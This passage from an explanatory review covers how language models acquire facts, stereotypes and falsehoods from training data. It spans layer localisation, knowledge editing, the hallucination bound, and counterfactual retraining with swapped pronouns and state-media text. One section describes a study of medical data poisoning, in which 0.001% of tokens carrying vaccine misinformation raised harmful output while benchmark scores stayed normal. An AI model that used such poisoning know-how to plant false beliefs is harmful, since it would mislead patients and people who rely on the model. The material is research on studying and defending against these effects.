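Simple questions alone would have shown no difference between the two models. The multiple-choice result is the weakest evidence in the table, because the Referencing text includes multiple-choice questions, and Zhang and colleagues warn that training on one of these templates makes the multiple-choice test meaningless. The two-step questions avoid this problem, since neither text puts a country and an animal together as question and answer. The gap remained in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3, which the team fine-tuned with a method that needs less computation. It scored 35.0% on two-step questions after the Narrative text and 91.2% after the Referencing text. The Referencing text's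 advantage was smaller for real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that combined several of these facts, LLaMA 3 8B scored 61.3% after direct statements and 74.6% after the Referencing form.

Zhang and colleagues looked for where the new knowledge was stored by resetting the fine-tuned parameters to their earlier values, one layer after another, and checking which resets lowered the scores. After the Narrative text, answers to simple questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers. After the Referencing text, they depended on changes in the lowest third of the layers, nearest the input. Answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third after either text. The team concluded that the model stores co-occurrence mostly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

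The team tested a remedy based on this division. They trained LLaMA 3 8B on the Narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers and trained it on the same text again. Its accuracy on two-step questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%, still far below the 92.5% reached with the Referencing text. Training only the lower layers from the start gave 40.5%. The team suggests this is because the lower layers also learn co-occurrence when no others can change. Ordinary training therefore tends to store co-occurrence in the upper layers, but they are not the only layers that can learn it.

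The experiment tested only fine-tuning on new facts. In pretraining, a well-known fact appears in thousands of documents, including questions, comparisons and passages that only imply it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety may be why pretrained models can reason with common facts. A fact that appears a few times in similar words is closer to the Narrative condition, but the experiment doesn't show how a model pretrained on it would score.

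### Where the network keeps associations

Feed-forward steps contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and researchers have looked for stored facts mainly there. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) described each such step as a store of paired keys and values:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a key, and the step multiplies it by the incoming vector x to measure how well the two match. The function f typically sets negative results to zero. Each remaining number determines how much of the corresponding row of V, called a value, is added to the output. A value can raise the scores of particular tokens, so a key that matches "capital" and "Canada" could have a value that raises the score of "Ottawa".

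Geva and colleagues tested this idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, found the 25 passages that best matched each one and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word, while keys in the upper layers more often responded to subjects, such as television programmes. The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top token was the actual next word of its key's best-matching passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical passage also activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value in at least 68% of cases, so an answer was a blend of many stored pairs.

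Later work supports the description of individual keys and values. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares them with the features that sparse autoencoders extract. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a layer's vectors using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

Editing experiments, which began with a method called causal tracing, seemed to show where individual facts were stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", after which GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. Researchers then copy vectors from the undisturbed run into the disturbed one, a few layers at a time, to see which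 restore the answer. On average, the largest effects came from fairly early feed-forward layers. ROME, an editing method that Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, therefore changes one of these layers so that the key for the Space Needle produces a different city, and it usually works.

Hase and colleagues found that successfully editing a fact at one layer is poor evidence that the model stores it there. They traced where GPT-J appeared to store 652 facts and edited each one at several layers. On average, the editing method ROME moved the model's probability for the new answer 99% of the way to certainty at its usual layer, and more than 96% of the way at every other layer tested except the last. Tracing suggested that many facts lay outside the layers that ROME and a related method normally edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding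 the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. An engineer can therefore override an association without finding where the model stored it.

The most recent evidence suggests that language models do not store each fact in a single place. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo 3 7B, using six question formats, including open questions, gap-filling, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a model that could retrieve a fact in one format should retrieve it in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases tested, it could not do so by the expected checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training). Facts that first appeared in gap-filling or open questions spread to other formats more often than those that first appeared in multiple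 choice, probably because recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it.

Elhelo and colleagues also searched for small groups of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off such a group for a country's official language reduced accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts, by at most 8%. The search selected for groups with this narrow effect, so the result shows that such groups exist, but other parameters may also contribute. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off a format's group reduced accuracy on questions about landmarks by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, and by 12% to 30% when it wrote out its reasoning first. When it reasons, the model seems to draw on the fact through other formats' parameters.

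An engineer who corrects a model's information about where Roku is headquartered, and checks the edit with a single open question, may therefore leave a model that still gives the old location when it answers multiple-choice questions or reasons through an answer.

### How recall rises with exposure

A sentence that appears more often produces more updates, so a model should recall frequent facts better. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), using 1,197 facts in 12 languages and saved checkpoints of an earlier OLMo 7B model. They estimated how often the model saw each fact by counting the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. After 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. On a logarithmic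 scale, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

Recall developed early. In English, accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 steps and then barely improved. The correlation with exposure was weak at 10,000 steps but reached 0.95 by 30,000.

Exposure is a much less reliable guide to whether a model will recall a single fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the cutoff count that best separated recalled from unrecalled facts. These cutoffs classified between 60% and 84% of facts correctly, depending on the language. The English result, 82%, was only slightly better than the roughly 80% they would have got by predicting that the model would recall every fact. In other languages, the model often recalled facts that appeared rarely. There were 384 such cases in Catalan, compared with only seven in English.

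Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English. When the model recalled a rare fact correctly, its vector for that fact was more similar to the English counterpart than when it got a rare fact wrong. Transfer was broader for languages that share the Latin alphabet with English, in which many names look alike. But many of the correct answers concerned relations with few possible answers, such as a place's continent, so some may have been lucky guesses. The study also covers only one model, trained mostly on English, and its counts cannot establish that exposure caused the recall. Establishing that would take experiments that remove co-occurrences from the training data.

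### The same process with an occupation and a pronoun

The same update rule applies to facts, such as the name of a capital city, and to stereotypes. In the earlier example, the nurse sentence continues with "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times. If the model starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, every sentence with "she" raises the score of "she" by 0.5 units, and every sentence with "he" lowers it by 0.5. The average change over the 100 sentences is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 upwards, and it falls to zero when the probability of "she" reaches 0.8. Because similar contexts share updates, "she" also becomes more likely after "the nurse explained that", even if the corpus never contains that phrase.

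A language model can learn to associate nurses with women even if its training text contains no statement that nurses are women. It learns the association from thousands of sentences about shifts, patients and hospitals that mention nurses alongside words such as "she". These sentences may all be accurate, so a filter for false or hostile statements would not remove them.

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) found some evidence of how gender is stored in a model small enough for researchers to know all of its training text. They trained the eight-layer model on 37 novels by women such as Jane Austen and George Eliot, then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that responded to 11 themes, including gender, marriage, class and duty. The number of selective features rose from 4 in the first layer to 147 in the seventh, and gender and family were the most prominent themes.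 Features in deeper layers tended to respond to several themes at once, partly because the test phrases combine themes. "His wife", for example, counts as male, female and marriage. They did not test whether changing a feature would change what the model writes, so they located representations of gender without showing that these produce stereotyped text.

A stored stereotype can compete with information in the sentence, much as Toronto competes with Ottawa as the capital of Canada. Hu and colleagues tested models on 40 occupations, using incomplete prompts such as "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother. The carpenter is a". When the clue (here, "grandmother") contradicted the occupation's usual gender, the correct word took a lasting lead at a later layer than when the clue agreed with it. But the intermediate layers did not show the stronger temporary preference for the wrong answer that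 they had found with capitals. The association delayed the correct answer, but there is less evidence that the models first settled on the stereotype and then corrected it.

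## How false, contradictory and worthless text is learned

A language model learns a false statement the same way it learns that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, so the harm a false page does depends on the rest of the corpus. Errors that many pages repeat consistently compete with the truth more strongly than scattered ones. Gibberish and lists of serial numbers teach no falsehoods, though they can slow the learning of facts. A model trained on an error-free corpus still gives false answers, because the corpus mentions many people and things only once and many more not at all.

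### Scattered and coherent errors

If half of the text on a question is wrong, a learner that matches the corpus frequencies gives the wrong answers half of the probability. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether real training does better. In the main experiment, 5,000 mathematics problems each appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random, so a step whose correct result is 2x + 15 might end in 2x + 11. In the other, all wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c for brackets.

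Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on each version and measured how much probability the correct solution received:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)]

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written for that problem, 12 on average for the random errors and one for the false rule. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%. At 86 million parameters, the largest size in this experiment, the correct solution's share of the probability was 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule. The second figure is slightly under 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, it was 49.3%. The models therefore favoured correct mathematics only when the errors did not follow a consistent rule.

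Earlier experiments on contradictory data mostly compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which exaggerates a model's preference for the truth. A model that gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and splits the other 0.5 evenly among ten wrong solutions has no overall preference for the truth, but the correct solution is still ten times as probable as any wrong one. In Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution's share was 59.0%, but it rose to 77.6% when the only error counted was the one in the corpus. Pairwise accuracy, or how often the correct solution got the better average score per token, was 87.4%. In a separate test on the smallest models, replacing one false rule with two, assigned to problems at random, raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, while the share stayed at about 48%.

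A system that always picks the most likely token can show users the correct answer simply because probability is split among several wrong ones. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions this way, those trained with random errors got 52.8% of problems right, and those trained with the false rule got 35.5%.

Why models favour correct answers over scattered errors is less clear. Krestnikov began with the idea that training favours whichever set of answers has the shorter description, since a model can reuse one rule for thousands of problems but has to memorise random errors one by one. Two experiments failed to confirm this. For example, a false rule with 64 stored constants should have been easier to reject than a rule with one, but the correct answer's share of the probability was no higher. The predictability of the errors had a clearer effect. In models with 474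 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when chance determined which of many possible wrong answers appeared, and 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined it. Models of up to 3.08 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The lower figure may reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a shift towards the errors, because the correct answer still had nearly twice the probability of the particular wrong answer that the digit selected.

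Repetition can make a false rule more common than the correct one when the two would otherwise be tied. When wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the models preferred the wrong solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 they preferred it in 90%. Pairwise comparison is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong solution. On the web, a much-copied page or a country's state media can repeat a falsehood in this way. Scattered errors did less damage, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the models gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

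These results come from small models and mostly from mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct, was an exception. Models preferred the correct solution over it 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov could not identify why. The three smaller model sizes in the main experiment, from 3.5 to 26 million parameters, showed no preference for correct solutions even against random errors, although the measure understates the preference in models that small.

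Facts may also behave differently from sums. A model can learn to multiply, but no rule yields the capital of Australia, so the nine-point advantage may not exist for capitals. Krestnikov tested consistent falsehoods on Wikipedia paragraphs, altering half of them so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out the false version here either. Random substitutions gave no usable figure because there were too many possible wrong paragraphs.

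### Medical falsehoods in 0.001% of the training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on The Pile, a public corpus that includes a large collection of medical papers, after replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation in ordinary prose. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with about 2,000 articles containing false claims about vaccines. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The altered models still did as well as unaltered ones on the benchmarks that researchers routinely use for medical language models.

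The paper's supplement helps explain how both results can be true. The models, with 1.3 or 4 billion parameters, completed openings such as "side effects of" or "risks for" followed by the name of a vaccine, and the researchers read hundreds of the resulting passages to judge whether they were harmful. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, plus questions about research abstracts and some general language tests. An average over all of medicine barely changes when a model has learned false claims about one subject. Alber and colleagues therefore propose checking the answers themselves against a medical knowledge base.

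A tiny share of a corpus can have this effect because the model learns frequencies within each context. Suppose a corpus contains 200 true sentences about the side effects of a rarely discussed drug. Adding 100 sentences that repeat one false claim would give that claim a third of the probability in this context, though they make up only a few thousand tokens out of billions. In The Pile, the names of particular medications were among the rarest medical terms the team counted, so medicine has many such rarely discussed subjects.

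The experiment simulated deliberate poisoning, in which someone plants false text for developers to collect, but the training loss is computed the same way for planted falsehoods and honest mistakes. The measured rise was modest. It was found in base models, which complete text, so it does not show how much of the misinformation would remain after post-training.

### Worthless text and the capacity for facts

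Useless text may compete with facts for a model's limited number of parameters. Testing this requires measuring how much a model has stored. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because they had chosen the values themselves, they knew exactly how much information each biography contained. For example, one university out of 300 provides log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and a whole biography contains 47.6 bits, excluding the name.

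Researchers trained models with between one million and half a billion parameters on biographies, and used how accurately each model predicted the names and values in them to calculate how many bits it had stored. The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit after 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters could store the biographies of roughly four million people. Changing the architecture made little difference after 1,000 exposures. After some fine-tuning, the models could use what they had stored to answer questions.

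Allen-Zhu and Li then mixed the useful biographies with junk, which made up seven-eighths of the tokens. The junk was biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so large that most never appeared and few appeared twice. Training ran eight times as long, which kept exposures to each useful fact at 100. Even so, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as without the junk. The table gives the losses relative to 100 exposures without junk.

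| Other seven-eighths of the tokens | Exposures to each useful fact | Loss of capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Junk about people who rarely recur | 100 | 20-fold |
| The same | 300 | 3-fold |
| The same | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| The same | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| The same, with a tag on useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
| The same, with a tag on useful text | 300 | None |
| Biographies of only 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | 100 | None |

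The tag was a special token at the start of every useful biography. Adding it is like putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia paragraph, and the developer doesn't have to tell the model which tag marks reliable text. The effect would probably be smaller in a real corpus, since no website contains only useful facts or is the only source of them. The junk in this experiment was also fluent and correctly formatted, so a filter that removes garbled pages would have kept it. Deduplication would have removed much of the repetitive text that did no harm.

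Ordinary web text can also keep a model from learning facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with educational web pages and trained models with 70 million parameters. When biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the mixture, the models memorised almost none of them. Above 30%, accuracy rose steadily. At a share of 20%, accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. Repetition usually improves recall, but here it had little effect because the models could reduce their prediction error more by learning the web pages.

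Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. Training lowers the average loss, so capacity is best used to store whatever lowers that average most. Storing one person's birthday helps only when that person comes up, whereas storing a common pattern in web text helps on many pages. Below the threshold, all of the model's capacity reduces the loss more when it stores web patterns, so the best solution stores no biographies. A larger model has already captured the most valuable patterns, so additional capacity gains less from web text and rarer facts become worth storing. The team found that the critical share falls predictably as models grow, and that discarding some of the biographies at random, so that the rest appeared more often, increased the total number memorised.

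Longer training recovered most of the loss in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment but recovered none of it here. A likely reason is that their junk contained little that a model could learn, while web text contains far more than a small model can store. The result also complicates choosing data mixtures by testing small models, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, because a small model may learn nothing from a source that would benefit a large one.

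Text with no structure does a different kind of damage. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaced some training sequences with random tokens. Its analysis of attention suggests that models trained from scratch waste effort learning to use corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens. Models wasted less effort when they first trained briefly on artificial sequences that looked random but followed hidden patterns. After 65 million tokens of this warm-up, a one-billion-parameter model needed up to 49% less natural text to reach the same loss as a model trained without it. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) points out that some tokens appear far more often than others in real garbled pages, so these pages are probably harder for a model to ignore than uniformly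 random tokens.

### Facts that appear only once

Some false answers don't come from false or worthless text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model must produce them at some minimum rate, even if every sentence in its corpus is true.

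The argument starts by estimating how often questions will concern people whom the corpus never mentions. Suppose a corpus has N examples, each giving one person's true birthday, and let μ(c) be the probability that an example concerns person c. The expected share of examples about people who appear exactly once is

Σ μ(c) [1 − μ(c)]^(N−1)

where the sum runs over all people. The same expression gives the probability that a new example, drawn after N − 1 others, concerns someone whom none of those others mentioned. In a large corpus, one example more or less hardly matters. If 20% of the examples concern people who appear once, then about 20% of future questions will concern people who do not appear at all, provided that questions and training examples follow the same distribution. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

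M is the share of questions about these absent people. An answer is "prominent" if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. If k of the 365 dates are prominent for every absent person, the right date is among them with probability k/365, because the corpus contains no clue to it. An average of k × 364/365 prominent dates are therefore wrong. Each has a probability above 1/364, so together they contribute at least M × k/365 to the error rate.

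The remaining errors follow from calibration, which here means that the model gives prominent answers exactly as often as true text contains them. True text gives a date that is not prominent in at least M × (1 − k/365) of all cases, and a calibrated model must give non-prominent answers equally often. Only two of these can be acceptable for any question, the right date and "I don't know", and each has a probability of at most 1/364. The rest are wrong. Adding both sources of error gives

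error rate ≥ M × k/365 + M × (1 − k/365) − 2/364 = M − 2/364

The number k cancels, so the model cannot escape by concentrating its guesses on a few dates or by spreading them over many. The full theorem replaces M with s, the observed share of examples about people who appear once. It also allows for chance and for imperfect calibration:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model gives prominent answers and how often true text contains them. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. With a billion examples, s = 0.2 and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 19%, which Kalai and colleagues round to 20%. They describe a learning method that comes close to this minimum, so the bound cannot be raised much without further assumptions.

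The share s is a fraction of the training examples, not of the people in them. If 1,000 examples cover 200 people who appear once and 40 celebrities who appear 20 times each, s is 20%, although 83% of the people appear only once.

The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the corpus helps to predict them. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, or for a person's native language when the corpus gives their birthplace. The other is that the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a model gave prominent answers too rarely or too often, scaling their probabilities up or down would lower the training loss, so δ is close to zero once training has reached a minimum. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its actual accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards.

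The proof also assumes that every training example is true and that each fact has only one wording. Real corpora violate both conditions, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise the error rate. Removing false pages can therefore reduce a base model's error rate only to the level set by rare facts.

Assistants can make fewer false statements than base models. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise responds "I don't know" makes no false statements, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, because people who write about an obscure person's birthday normally give a date. Post-training can make a model behave more like this program, although most benchmarks discourage that by giving no credit for abstaining.

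The bound extends an earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). Kalai and Vempala point out that their result gives no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear several times. Models do make such errors, as GPT-J did about the owner of Bell Labs, so there must be other causes, such as limited capacity or competition from a stronger association. After 100 exposures to each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li's models had stored only about half of what they could hold. The share of facts that appear once is therefore the minimum error rate for an ideal learner, and real base models probably exceed it.

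Giving up calibration helps only if the model also stops producing new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show this under two assumptions, that true statements are a tiny fraction of all plausible ones and that the corpus gives no means of telling which unseen statements are true. Almost every statement the model produces outside its training data is then false, whether or not it is calibrated, and a larger corpus does not change this if the model keeps producing such statements. The second assumption rules out generalisation. A model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it has never seen, so the result applies to birthdays and other arbitrary details rather than to everything new that a model writes.

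Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by varying how often facts recurred. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, director, genre and year. As the share of records that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false records stayed well below the share that appeared once because calibration also worsened, which the bound permits.

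Miao and Kearns then deliberately made a model's calibration worse by repeating some of its training examples. They fine-tuned a small transformer on invented biographies, about 28% of which appeared once, and repeated a random 5% of the training examples ten times in the final stage. False statements fell by roughly 40%, and the model's accuracy when asked for particular facts hardly changed. The timing that works depends on the architecture. In two GPT-2 models, repetition at the end increased false statements, while repetition at the start reduced them by 8% to 10%. These results call into question the routine removal of duplicates, which increases the number of facts that a model sees only once. However, Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained this way may bring up the repeated facts too often, in which case it would make fewer errors but have a new bias towards whatever its developers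 chose to repeat.

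## Experiments that change the training data and measure the model

Liu and colleagues found a correlation between exposure and recall, but this does not show that the model learned the facts from the documents they counted. France and Paris often appear together, but each also often appears without the other, and a search for both names would miss many paraphrases of the fact. Either the separate mentions or the missed paraphrases could explain good recall.

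Researchers can separate these explanations by training a model twice, once on the original text and once on an altered version, and keeping everything else the same. Any reliable difference between the two models is then an effect of the alteration. The experiments with invented countries and biographies worked in a similar way, but researchers wrote the text for the purpose, so the results show what a model can learn from such text. Researchers can test what a model did learn from real documents by altering the corpus that contains them.

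### Repeating part of OLMo 2's training

Training a large model twice is expensive. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, cite a 2023 experiment in which Kandpal and colleagues deleted every document containing certain pairs of terms, 30% of the corpus, and then trained a new model from scratch. Their own method repeats only a short stretch of pretraining. They used OLMo 2, whose developers published its training text and many checkpoints, in versions with one billion and seven billion parameters. Starting from one checkpoint, training on the original text gives a model M, and training on the altered text gives a model M′. The effect of the alteration on a set of test questions is

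effect = accuracy(M′) − accuracy(M)

The team first chose facts that the model had learned during the stretch. These came from ParaRel, a collection of Wikidata facts written as sentences to complete, such as "The capital city of Greece is". A fact counted as learned at a checkpoint if the model first picked the right answer from a list at that checkpoint and kept picking it for thousands of steps, which ruled out most lucky guesses. The team then searched the stretch for documents that contained both names in a fact, such as Greece and Athens, and replaced each document with an unrelated one from the following stretch, almost always of exactly the same length. Finally, they restarted training from the earlier checkpoint on the altered text, for 500 steps with the smaller model and 150 with the larger.

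Nadkarni and colleagues found that two training runs on identical data produced different models, which they attribute to noise from spreading the calculation over many processors. They therefore trained each version five times and compared the averages.

Removing the documents that contained both names lowered both models' accuracy on the chosen facts, although these documents made up only 0.5% to 4.7% of that stretch of training data. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the removal had not made the models worse in general. Co-occurrence therefore helps cause recall, but it was not the whole cause. Accuracy on the chosen facts stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that of a program that always gives the most common answer for the relation. If the models had learned these facts only from the pairs in that stretch, they should have done no better than this program.

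When the team instead removed every document that mentioned either name, the model did not learn the facts at all. Documents that mention only Greece or only Athens therefore seem to contribute too. The model may combine information from several of them, or they may reinforce something it learned from earlier text. This version of the experiment is much cruder. It replaced between 17% and 44% of the documents and up to 53% of the tokens, so it can't identify which documents the model needed.

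The team also ran the reverse experiment, moving documents containing both names from the following stretch into the current one. The models learned many of the facts earlier, but not all of them, although the original models had learned every one by the end of the following stretch. The team then replaced the documents containing both names with others that expressed the same relation between different names, such as a page about France and Paris in place of one about Greece and Athens. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with unrelated replacements.

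All of these stretches came from the first 3,150 steps of pretraining, when the models were learning most of the facts in the test. Later text mentions the same names, so a model that has not learned a fact by step 2,000 may learn it by step 10,000. The experiment therefore shows that particular documents affect when a model learns a fact, but not whether the finished model would lack the fact without them. The finished model is more likely to lack a fact that only a few documents mention.

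### Swapping "he" and "she"

Nadkarni and colleagues applied the same method to gender stereotypes, using a test called WinoBias. It contains 783 pairs of sentences, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he." The model has to say which person the pronoun refers to. The model's bias is its accuracy when the pronoun matches the majority gender in that person's occupation, according to US employment statistics, minus its accuracy when the pronoun does not match.

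The team selected pairs in which the model was right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other one. In every document that named one of the occupations in those pairs, they then changed all pronouns of the stereotyped gender to the other gender. For example, "he" became "she" throughout any page that mentioned a mostly male occupation. These changes affected between 4.5% and 12.1% of the documents in the stretch but less than 1% of the tokens.

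After retraining, the bias was smaller in both models, for mostly male and mostly female occupations alike. The one-billion-parameter model had been more biased and improved more. The result agrees with a 2023 experiment by Biderman and colleagues, who swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in the pretraining of another family of models, Pythia. A model will look less biased when retested on questions chosen because it failed them, but the team ruled out this explanation by comparing the altered runs with new runs on the original text.

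This is the most direct evidence so far that a model learns occupational stereotypes from pronouns that appear near the names of occupations. However, the larger model's test used only 29 pairs for mostly male occupations and 18 for mostly female ones, so a single answer in the smaller group changes accuracy by more than five points. The swap also changed pronouns that referred to other people on the page, such as a patient or a relative, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of statements about the workers. Because the experiment reversed the pronouns instead of balancing them, it shows that the text affects the bias, but not how much bias would remain with a balanced corpus.

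### State media in Chinese training text

Political bias is harder to test, because the text that carries it is often hard to recognise and the models that most people use are closed to outsiders. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, five of them about China, of whether government-controlled news affects what chatbots write about governments. The researchers used about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to central government scripts, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content. They call this material state-coordinated media.

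The first study searched for this material in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article to reach a similarity of 0.2, where 1 is a complete match. Two research assistants read samples of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

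Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would have left most of the copied text in the training data. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes this as recirculation, in which the same phrases pass through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary web text.

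Waight and colleagues also report that matches to state-coordinated text outnumbered matches to Chinese Wikipedia's text by 12 to 1 when they searched for both in the same way. The ratio to documents from Chinese Wikipedia itself was about 41 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because it sets passages copied anywhere on the web against pages hosted on a single site.

The choice of measure matters as much for other languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) counted only pages on the websites of state outlets, a category that included independent public broadcasters. These pages made up 0.2% of the Chinese text in the open corpus FineWeb-2, 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur. A model's Uyghur may therefore depend heavily on a handful of publishers, even without counting copies of their articles on other sites.

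Companies rarely disclose their training data, so the second study looked for indirect evidence that commercial models had seen state-coordinated text. The researchers found 20-word phrases typical of this text, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked how closely the models reproduced the rest. The models closely reproduced the rest of between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The official phrases were no easier to guess, since only 6% of their openings always had the same continuation in CulturaX, compared with 44% for the other phrases. The models had therefore almost certainly seen the official wording in training, but the test did not measure whether it changed their answers to political questions.

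### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

Only the third study changed the training data and measured the result. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text. The first was news scripted by the government. The second was unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the first group by broad topic, year and length. The last was ordinary web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that matched state-coordinated media. The team then trained every version on the same examples of how to answer questions, most of them in English.

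Each version answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 not trained on the added text. If the added text had no overall effect, about 50% of answers would be judged more favourable. After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news (at most 3.3 million tokens), the share was almost 80%. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also raised it, but by less.

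The run with ordinary web pages shows that some of the effect came from training on Chinese text of any kind. The effect of government scripting is the difference between the runs, which is smaller than the gap between 50% and 80%. The score measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, and individual answers could differ greatly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on 64,000 examples of scripted news denied it and described China as a democracy, while the version trained on the same number of web pages called China an autocratic state.

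The team obtained similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, so the effect is not limited to one model. Its size in commercial training is harder to judge. The added articles were the last training text before the question-answering examples, and later training text tends to have more influence than earlier text. A company would mix such articles with trillions of other tokens. The effect was also weaker when the question-answering examples were in Chinese instead of English, so it depends on the post-training data too.

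Training on scripted news affected answers in Chinese most. It also affected answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which both share some tokens with Chinese. The effect in English was smaller. If commercial models learned from the same material, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### Commercial models in two languages

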